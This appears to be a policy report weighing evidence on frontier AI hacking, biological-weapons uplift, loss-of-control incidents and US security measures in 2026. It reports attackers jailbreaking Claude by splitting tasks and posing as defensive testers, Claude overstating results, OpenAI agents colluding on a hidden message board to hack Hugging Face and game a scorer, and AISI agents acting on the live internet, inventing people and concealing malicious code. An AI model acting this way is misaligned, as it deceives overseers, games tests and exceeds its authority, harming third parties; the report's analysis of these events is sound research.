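If attackers need five days to turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack, a department that takes 50 days to fix the flaw is exposed for 45 days, and one that takes eight days is exposed for three. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the two departments are exposed for 49 days and seven days. The faster department is still much safer, but its exposure has more than doubled.

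The number of flaws matters as much as the speed of repair. Over a long period, the average number of unrepaired flaws equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the days each one takes to fix. With invented arrival rates and Narayan's two repair times, the sums come out like this:

| New flaws per day | Days to repair each | Flaws open at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
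| 6.25 | 8 | 50 |
| 20 | 8 | 160 |

Cutting repair time to eight days therefore offsets a sixfold rise in new flaws, but a larger rise would leave the government with more unrepaired flaws than it started with. Mozilla's rate of fixing bugs rose about twentyfold, but that was for one product in one month, and the first search with a powerful new tool probably finds mistakes that had accumulated for years. The rate could fall once engineers have fixed those mistakes, or stay high if each new model finds flaws that the last one missed.

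Narayan's figure measures time from when somebody on the government's side identifies a weakness, so it excludes any time when only an attacker knew about it. It covers government systems, not private banks or electricity companies. A short typical time can also hide a few very old systems that nobody can patch. The figure also doesn't show that fewer attacks succeeded, or that AI did the repairs, since Narayan credited the monitoring service. A series of government hackathons provides better evidence that AI helps defenders. Officials used frontier models to find over 400 flaws in public sector software and then had them patched.

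### AISI's simulated networks

Finding a flaw is only one part of an attack. An intruder usually has to get into one computer, steal passwords, move to other machines and take control of something valuable, without losing track of the steps. AISI tests whether models can do this on a "cyber range", a practice network built to be attacked.

One of AISI's cyber ranges simulates a company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and later in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

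When an attack has many steps, a modest gain in reliability at each one can turn a model that usually gets stuck into one that usually finishes. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a model had one try at each, it would need to succeed at about 96.3% of steps to finish three times in ten, and at about 98.4% to finish six times in ten. This is only a rough illustration, because steps in real attacks differ in difficulty and a model can often try again.

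Ten attempts is a very small sample. If Mythos Preview's ability had not changed between the two sets of runs, luck would still produce a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 successes more than a third of the time. The results show that these models can complete the attack, but they are poor evidence that one model is better than another.

The practice networks are also easier than real targets. The Bank of England describes them as small and undefended, with nobody trying to detect or block an intruder. Banks have staff and software to do both, so a model that is easy to detect could score well on AISI's tests and still fail against a bank. But AISI has also given reasons why its tests may underestimate the best that current models can do.

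Even so, progress has been fast. Two years earlier, models could complete only short, self-contained hacking tasks. By July 2026 the latest models had become the first to complete both of AISI's harder ranges. In a separate test of reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its original code, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to finish a task that would take a human expert about 12 hours. The longest task in AISI's set of shorter cyber tests would also take an expert 12 hours, so the institute will need harder tests to measure much further improvement.

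It also needs access to the models. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Washington had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from trying some new models. Narayan announced in October that AISI had resumed its work, including tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

### What attackers have done so far

The most detailed public account of a real attack run largely by AI came from Anthropic in November 2025. The company reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Claude then looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data.

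Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of important decisions. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude's output also overstated its findings, sometimes listing passwords that didn't work or describing public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

This evidence is important because it involves real victims, which AISI's tests do not, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic describing its own product. Anthropic could see the attackers' conversations with Claude, so it was well placed to know what they had done. However, security researchers complained that it did not publish the technical traces that would let others check the account or look for the same intruders. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence, so it has some interest in people believing that AI attacks are formidable. But admitting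 that spies had used its model is bad publicity, and the unflattering details about Claude's mistakes make the account more believable.

The campaign also fits a 2023 forecast by British officials, who thought AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025. In Anthropic's account, people still chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

Evidence of wider use is patchy. In November 2026 the NCSC reported that Russian hackers were adapting and retraining open-source models, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Such models suit spies because no company can monitor their conversations or close their accounts. But The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* reported in August that although companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches, nobody had yet observed widespread exploitation of the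 newly disclosed flaws.

That absence counts against the most alarming predictions, which implied a surge of attacks within months of Mythos Preview. It isn't conclusive, because victims may not know they have an intruder, and an attack written by AI can look like one written by a person. Detection can also be very slow. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal took months to come to light, and that was an AI system exceeding its limits rather than a spy trying to hide.

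People can also easily assume that AI was involved in an incident when nobody has shown that it was. In late November 2026 Britain's work and pensions ministry took services offline after a cyber attack, following a string of technology outages. The Cyprus Mail reported the attack and the outages in an article about the "huge risks" of frontier AI, although the ministry was still trying to understand the cause of the attack.

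### What the officials claimed

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of banks in April 2026 to discuss Mythos Preview. The meeting shows that they took the model seriously, but it is not independent evidence of what the model can do. Governments were then relying largely on Anthropic's own findings and on early tests by AISI, whose staff called Mythos Preview the most capable model they had tested.

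Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, spoke about the model in New York the same month. According to City AM's *Bank of England*, he suggested that the model threatened the world economy as much as the war in Iran, but his quoted words are more careful. He said that Anthropic "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", and asked how far the model could identify exploitable weaknesses in other systems, which was still an open question in April.

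A month later, Britain's Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, made a much bolder claim. Their *joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience* said that current models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", with greater speed and scale and at lower cost. This is true of some tasks, such as the 12-hour problem that GPT-5.5 solved in ten minutes, but it goes too far as a general statement. In July the Bank itself wrote that AISI's results did not show that models could reliably attack well-defended targets.

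On 22 June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, published *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). In it, six officials warned that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They gave no data, named no incident and did not explain how they had reached that view.

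The statement is so brief that people could read different things into it. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported that the alliance expected advanced hacking abilities to become available to the public within the year. That forecast is reasonable, given how quickly open models catch up, but the officials did not make it in those words. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the US House Homeland Security Committee, responded by warning that China was months or even weeks from matching American frontier AI, although the statement doesn't mention China.

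The lack of evidence matters less because the advice is inexpensive to follow and would be sound even if the forecast were wrong. The officials told business leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install patches faster, replace unsupported software, limit who can log in to critical systems, and rehearse for a break-in. They admitted that "these actions are not new", and CyberScoop found the guidance largely unchanged in decades. But the statement would be a weak basis for expensive or restrictive measures, such as the order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models ten days earlier. According to CyberScoop, older Claude models and open Chinese ones could already do what had alarmed officials in that case.

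The NCSC gave a more specific warning on 3 November. Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical national infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. The agency judged it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware would hit that infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. On the scale British analysts used in 2023, "highly likely" means a probability of 80–90%.

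An attack far less serious than a nationwide power cut could fulfil the forecast. For example, a criminal could use a model to write part of his ransomware and then attack a water company's office computers. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes an even more modest assessment, which the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had described in June. It was highly likely that attackers would use AI by 2028 "against known vulnerabilities in legacy technology" in critical infrastructure, meaning old systems with flaws that defenders already know about. Given what Anthropic reported in 2025, a high probability for either event seems reasonable. Neither forecast covers how much damage an attack would do.

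Horne blamed organisations more than AI. He said Britain had spent decades "doing tech on the cheap", and that attackers could now find and exploit the resulting weaknesses at a scale that was once unimaginable. He also judged China to be the country best placed to use AI against British infrastructure. That judgement is harder to assess because the intelligence behind it is secret, and China has repeatedly denied such accusations. The NCSC had earlier assessed that AI systems installed inside critical infrastructure almost certainly give attackers more to attack.

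The Bank of England is more concerned about how closely financial firms depend on each other than about any single break-in. On 26 November, its Financial Policy Committee wrote in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that advances in AI agents and open-weight models were making cyber and operational risks "a more prominent threat to financial stability". Banks use many of the same cloud companies and software. If an attack, a bad patch or a precautionary shutdown disables one shared supplier, several banks can fail to make payments on the same day.

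This argument assumes less about AI than most of the others. It holds even if no model can breach a well-defended bank, as long as attackers can reach a poorly defended supplier or the rush to patch causes outages. The Bank said recent failures at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services were a reminder of how much firms rely on them, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The failures are evidence of that reliance, but they do not show that AI made either one more likely.

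Bailey had made a similar argument in August as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors cross-border risks. In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, he called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" facing the global financial system. He asked firms to prepare for disruption at many companies at once and to be able to rebuild critical systems from bare machines. Britain's latest risk register includes a scenario in which that ability would be useful. According to The Record, officials imagine attackers overwriting the data on financial companies' hard drives. Recovery could then take years, and customers might rush to withdraw money because they no longer trusted their balances. Officials chose this planning scenario for its severity, and nobody has shown that AI could cause it.

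### Senator Warner's claim about the NSA

In June 2026 Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's intelligence committee, claimed that Mythos had broken into almost all of the classified systems of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The claim is contested, and it would be a mistake to rely on it. If literally true, it would be the strongest available evidence that a model can defeat a well-defended target.

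A lot depends on what "broken into" means. The government normally keeps classified networks apart from the public internet, so an outsider could not directly reach them with a model. An authorised test is more plausible. But testers might have started the model inside a network, or given it passwords or the software's source code, and they might have told the defenders not to interfere. They might also have counted a system as broken into once the model found a serious flaw, even if it never took control. Any of these results would be worrying, but some would be little harder to achieve than breaking into AISI's practice networks.

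Warner's job gives him access to secret briefings, so he may know things that outside experts don't. But the public has only a politician's short summary of a technical result and can't examine the test. The head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate signed the Five Eyes statement that same month, and it contains no mention of such a breach. That proves little either way, since the agency would be very unlikely to disclose one publicly.

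### The encryption statements of 2 December 2026

On 2 December the NSA urged owners of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new forms of encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that affected some systems currently in use.

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of it depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. RSA, which helps secure much of the internet, relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve that problem, so governments have begun moving to "post-quantum" methods. Several of these rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The worry in December was that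 AI might find mathematical shortcuts through problems that people had assumed were safe.

Two official statements from that day sound contradictory. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information. But the NSA also said, in a joint statement with the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

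A threat can be significant without being immediate. The NSA was including quantum computers that nobody has built yet, and it was addressing people who must keep secrets for a long time. Spies can copy encrypted messages today and store them until they can be decrypted, and the NSA believes that adversaries are already doing so. If a military plan must stay secret for 20 years and its encryption will fail in 15, it needs stronger protection before it is sent. Online purchases are much less of a concern because their details don't need to stay secret for as long.

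The NSA's instructions are also less dramatic than they look. The agency told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some widely used to secure websites and sign software. Matishak and Martin point out that these methods already lack approval for US national security systems, and that the agency doesn't describe any of them as broken in its guidance. It suggests a larger version of RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change.

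The only recent discovery with public details came from Anthropic on 30 November. According to Sabin (2026), in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*, unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers who reviewed the work noted that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic agreed that the discovery had no practical consequences for today's security, but said it lowered "long-term confidence in structured lattices".

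This is in tension with the NSA's advice to move quickly to a family of methods that includes lattices. The agency's guidance leaves the lattice-based standards unchanged, presumably because officials worry less about an impractical attack on the new methods than about a future quantum computer breaking the old ones. The agency also wants systems built with "cryptographic agility", so that operators can quickly replace one encryption method with another. That would help whichever kind of mathematics turns out to be weak.

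Officials did not name the companies or the affected algorithms, or say whether the private disclosures went beyond what was already public. It isn't clear that they were referring to Anthropic's result. Sabin thinks the NSA's request suggests there may be further breakthroughs that remain secret. Officials may instead have used the news to speed up a change they already wanted. In June, Trump had signed an order with deadlines for post-quantum encryption between 2030 and 2035, and in March, Google had brought its own recommended date forward to 2029. Secrecy would be sensible if a real weakness existed, since publishing it would help attackers before defenders could respond, but it also leaves outsiders unable to tell which explanation is right.

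## How good is the evidence on biological weapons and loss of control?

Researchers can study AI hacking partly through real attacks. For biological weapons, they have to use harmless substitutes, because a realistic experiment would be dangerous and might break the law. Evidence on loss of control also came mostly from theory and laboratory tests until July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and at AISI went after real targets without being instructed to.

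### What a model would have to add

Making a biological weapon requires scientific knowledge, a workable plan, materials and equipment, and the practical skill to carry out the plan. Models are already strong on knowledge. In one test, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The questions were very hard. The leading model answered only 43.8% correctly, while virologists working within their own specialities managed 22.1% (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026).

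Practical skill is the disputed part. Biologists rely on tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up by doing the work, such as how to keep cells free of contamination or tell by eye whether they are healthy. Researchers have now made the comparison with an ordinary web search that British officials found missing in 2023:

| Study | What people did | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
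|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, using GPT-4 | 100 people answered questions about creating a biological threat | At most a mild gain, which could be chance |
| RAND, an American research institute | Teams planned an attack on paper | No statistically significant difference |
| A 2026 study of novices | Eight sets of digital biology tasks | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Active Site, using models of mid-2025 | 153 novices worked in a laboratory | No significant difference in completing the work |

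Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing the sizes of these effects because the tasks were so different. They conclude that AI helps mainly with digital work and much less with physical work.

Some researchers think the physical barrier is exaggerated. One analysis described in the review found that current frontier models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. A novice would need accurate guidance to succeed, but this doesn't prove that a novice could follow it.

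Robots might also take over some of the manual laboratory work. In one experiment in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly. Another system grew cells about as well as people do by hand. An attacker would still need the robot, the materials and somewhere to use them, but might need less manual skill.

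### The laboratory trial

The best public evidence on practical skill comes from a randomised trial that Active Site, an American non-profit, ran in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results.

The organisers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who scored the samples did not know which group each came from.

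The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA to a given design, and producing a virus of a kind widely used in gene therapy. These tasks resemble the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The group with AI did better on other measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached the step in 21 of them. Pooling results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made people somewhat less successful or more than doubled their chances. The researchers chose this pooled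 analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

The models helped most with step-by-step procedures. They often gave wrong answers about which DNA sequences and chemicals to use, mistakes that a beginner would struggle to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with access to AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

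The models of 2025 may have made a difference that the trial failed to detect. Because so few people finished, the trial had about a 64% chance of missing an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, and a 27% chance of missing one that tripled them.

The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. Companies launched four new frontier models while the study was under way, according to *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a co-author's reflections on the trial published by METR, an American research organisation that tests AI systems. People may also get better at using the models. The participants had only four hours of training with AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

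Other features of the trial may have made success easier than it would be for an attacker. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. The co-author writing for METR says it's not yet clear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

Even so, the result should make people less confident in predictions based only on written tests. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the result. Hong and colleagues cite a forecast from this survey that 27% of people with AI would complete the core sequence, compared with 12% of those without it. Both figures were much too high, and the expected advantage of 15 percentage points did not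 appear. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of the risk when they saw the results.

One objection is that novices are the wrong people to study. The essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more and will come first, because they already have most of the necessary skills. Chan and colleagues similarly point out that a state weapons programme may gain less from AI in relative terms, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in the hands of well-equipped specialists. A laboratory trial with novices can't settle this, and a trial with experts would be harder to run because expert volunteers are scarce, success at new research is difficult to define, and the work could produce dangerous knowledge.

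### What developers say about newer models

In 2025 several companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as examples. OpenAI called its decision a "precautionary approach" and said that it lacked "definitive evidence" of the danger. These decisions show only that the companies' tests could no longer establish that the models were safe, though they are often taken as admissions that the models were dangerous.

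The evidence on 2026 models is stronger for experts doing written planning tasks. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview included a trial with 33 doctoral-level biologists. Those with access to AI scored 0.64 out of 1 for plans about a catastrophic biological scenario, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. The gain was statistically significant, but the assessors judged none of the plans fully workable, and nobody tried them in a laboratory.

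In November, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a smaller exercise. Novices used either an early version of the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, to write plans for reconstructing a virus. Assessors checked each plan for 14 features it would need to succeed. The company acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant and that the exercise did not measure laboratory skill or access to materials.

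Reflection compared Beam with another model to find out how much danger the release would add to what people could already obtain. That comparison is sensible for one company but a poor way to judge the whole industry. If every company compares its model with the latest rival, each release can appear to add little danger while the total keeps growing. Comparing every model with the internet alone would show the total.

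Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Nobody appears to have published a trial comparable to Active Site's with models from 2026. Such studies are slow. Active Site's took four people more than a year, though its cost of $1.9 million is modest by the industry's standards. METR suggests running one about every six months to check whether the faster written tests can still be trusted.

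The companies' safeguards also don't cover specialised tools made by other people. Researchers have used Evo, a model trained on DNA, to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. Chan and colleagues found no published case of anyone designing a new human pathogen with AI and showing that it worked. But they cite a survey in which 61.5% of the biological tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that general AI agents can operate such tools for people who lack the training, and let experts test many more designs. A general model could therefore add to the danger without getting much better at biology itself.

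### Loss of control before July 2026

In 2023 British officials still regarded catastrophic loss of control as hypothetical. The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration that year commissioned a shared scientific assessment, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

More than 100 experts helped prepare the second edition, published in February 2026. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, is a pioneer of modern AI and has said publicly that he fears extreme outcomes. Governments nominated advisers but did not control the text, which makes no policy recommendations. It lists China but not the United States among the countries that nominated advisers, although many American researchers contributed.

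Under the report's strict definition, loss of control means that AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, the systems would have to be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability harmfully, and have enough access to computers or other resources to do so. Bengio and colleagues saw early signs of the necessary abilities, but judged that current systems could not yet combine them over long periods. In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it, but they usually failed in basic ways or were easy to catch.

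The report did not estimate the probability of loss of control. It recorded that experts disagree about whether outcomes such as human extinction are plausible, and concluded that there was not enough evidence to say how the behaviour of today's systems would develop in more capable ones. This assessment is still the closest thing to a shared international position, but it predates the summer's incidents.

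### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of automatically scored hacking challenges. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week later.

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the behaviour of AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other but used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*,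 about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack.

People disagree about why the agents did it. OpenAI first said they did it to steal solutions to the challenges, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026) reports that many of the agents' messages were about tricking the scorer into accepting answers to "impossible" challenges.

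Either way, the agents were cheating on a test, and neither explanation requires a wish to escape from people. Which explanation is right matters for preventing this from happening again, because locking away the solutions won't help much if agents attack other people's computers whenever a task seems impossible. Motives are also hard to establish from what agents write. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the records were partly unreliable.

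The investigation was independent in important ways. OpenAI did not pay for it, although the company supplied about $400,000 in credit for using its models. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the published report, but the investigators said they had marked every removal that was important to their conclusions.

The main weakness is how little the investigators were allowed to examine. Redwood Research (2026) explains that nearly all the data came from 7–13 July, and that the agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that their compromise of its systems continued after 13 July. Those events were outside the investigation, though they would be better evidence of whether agents can keep going when their developer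 doesn't want them to.

### AISI's July tests

AISI found a similar problem in its own work later that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went wrong, or about one in five, compared with 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. These rates are not reliable, because some agents found and reused material that an earlier one had left behind, and most of the actions belonged to one connected effort.

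In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to persuade a volunteer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

The agents did not break out of AISI's secure test environment. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to see the most the models could do. It had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended limits. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

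The institute is unsure how well the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. If it believed they were part of a simulation, the episode is weaker evidence of its willingness to deceive. It would still be a serious failure, because an agent that can't tell a test from the real world may attack real people by mistake.

AISI wrote that this kind of deception in pursuit of a goal had "until recently" been largely theoretical. This differs sharply from the language Britain used in 2023. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, prefers the term "genie behavior". The term fits the evidence well because a genie grants a wish in a way the person never wanted, without necessarily having a plan of its own.

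### From exceeding authority to lasting loss of control

The July incidents show that agents can exceed their authority in the real world, deceive people and work together without permission, but the incidents do not meet the international report's definition of loss of control. AISI stopped its tests and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alarm, and OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it learned what they had done.

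The delays before anyone noticed are more worrying, because being able to switch off an agent is of limited use until someone notices it is misbehaving. AISI's agents were active from 25 July, three days before the institute detected them. OpenAI needed a week to notice the Hugging Face breach, and the Medicare intrusion took months to come to light.

METR had assessed this risk a few months earlier with internal models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It found that agents could plausibly start small rogue operations but could not make them withstand a determined attempt to shut them down, according to the summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. The July incidents fit the finding that agents could start such operations, but they are weak evidence on whether the operations could withstand a shutdown attempt, because for most of the time nobody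 was trying to shut the agents down.

Sceptics doubt that such failures will lead to a catastrophe. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, has long argued that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they understand the physical world poorly and can't plan properly. He expects engineers to build safeguards into whatever later design succeeds. Bengio and colleagues describe other sceptics who think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

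Language models don't need human-level intelligence to cause serious trouble, even if LeCun is right about their limits. The agents at OpenAI sustained a coordinated attack over several days, five months after the international report described long-term autonomous operation as "not yet feasible". The attack makes it harder to rely on today's weaknesses as a safeguard, but it doesn't show that the same kind of system could resist every effort to stop it, which the most extreme scenarios require.

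The argument about monitoring has weakened more, because OpenAI and AISI have more experience with these systems than almost anyone and both were late to notice. A sceptic can reply that the remedies are ordinary engineering. AISI is restricting internet access and adding monitoring during tests, which might well have stopped its agents sooner. The institute says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

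## What has the United States done in the name of national security?

In 2026 the US government went from encouraging AI companies and placing few restrictions on them to intervening against particular companies and models. In March it barred Anthropic's products from defence contracts. On 2 June it asked developers for early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, and ten days later it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models. These actions came before agents at OpenAI and AISI attacked real targets in July, so those incidents cannot have caused them.

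Trump's earlier policy already included some government intervention in AI. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, lists a July 2025 statute that restricted foreign influence in the AI supply chain. The scholar Alondra Nelson, quoted by Hendrix, described the approach as "not the absence of AI regulation but its rearrangement" into areas such as trade and immigration. In 2026, officials began using security powers against an American developer.

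### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic was one of four American AI companies to win Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon later wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress, that the company did not think current models were reliable enough for such weapons and considered such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights.

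Negotiations failed. On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. This designation lets the Pentagon stop its contractors, as well as its own staff, from using a supplier's products in defence work. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court:

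| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | A federal district court in California | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No, according to two of the three judges |
| Ruling | August: the designation was illegal | 25 September: the designation was lawful |

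The rulings are easier to reconcile than they look. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Washington judges did not dispute the California court's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but held that the 2018 Act doesn't require a bad motive. The dissenting judge thought it did.

The California judge's ruling went beyond the wording of the statute. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge found Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" for the company's public statements about how the government should use AI.

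The Washington judges asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. They relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and on Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version of Claude after delivery. The judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

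A commander has good reason to worry about software that might refuse an order, but that worry would apply to almost any AI supplier, because every developer trains its own models and can update them, and most models refuse some requests. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. Anthropic differed mainly in the contract terms it wanted. The Pentagon could have bought from another supplier without restricting what its contractors use.

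On 20 October, 17 former national security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found reasons for it afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The four days between the announcement and the formal determination are weak evidence of this, because the dispute had already lasted for months and officials could have been preparing their case. The former officials' stronger point is that the Pentagon remained interested in Anthropic's Mythos model for cyber work while calling the company a risk.

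Varona (2026) reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic had also asked the court to reconsider. In mid-November the exclusion was still in force, and contractors that relied on Claude for Pentagon work risked breaking their contracts.

Trump has since extended the concern about unreliable suppliers to all AI companies. In a national security memorandum of 5 June (NSPM-11), he told agencies to make sure no company could disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that American personnel depend on.

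### What the order of 2 June asks of developers

Under Trump's executive order of 2 June, the government can examine some new models before most other people have access to them. The process has four stages, all voluntary for the developer:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials test the model's cyber abilities with classified benchmarks, and the NSA's director decides whether it passes the threshold.
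3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. Officials and the developer together choose which partners get the model early, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

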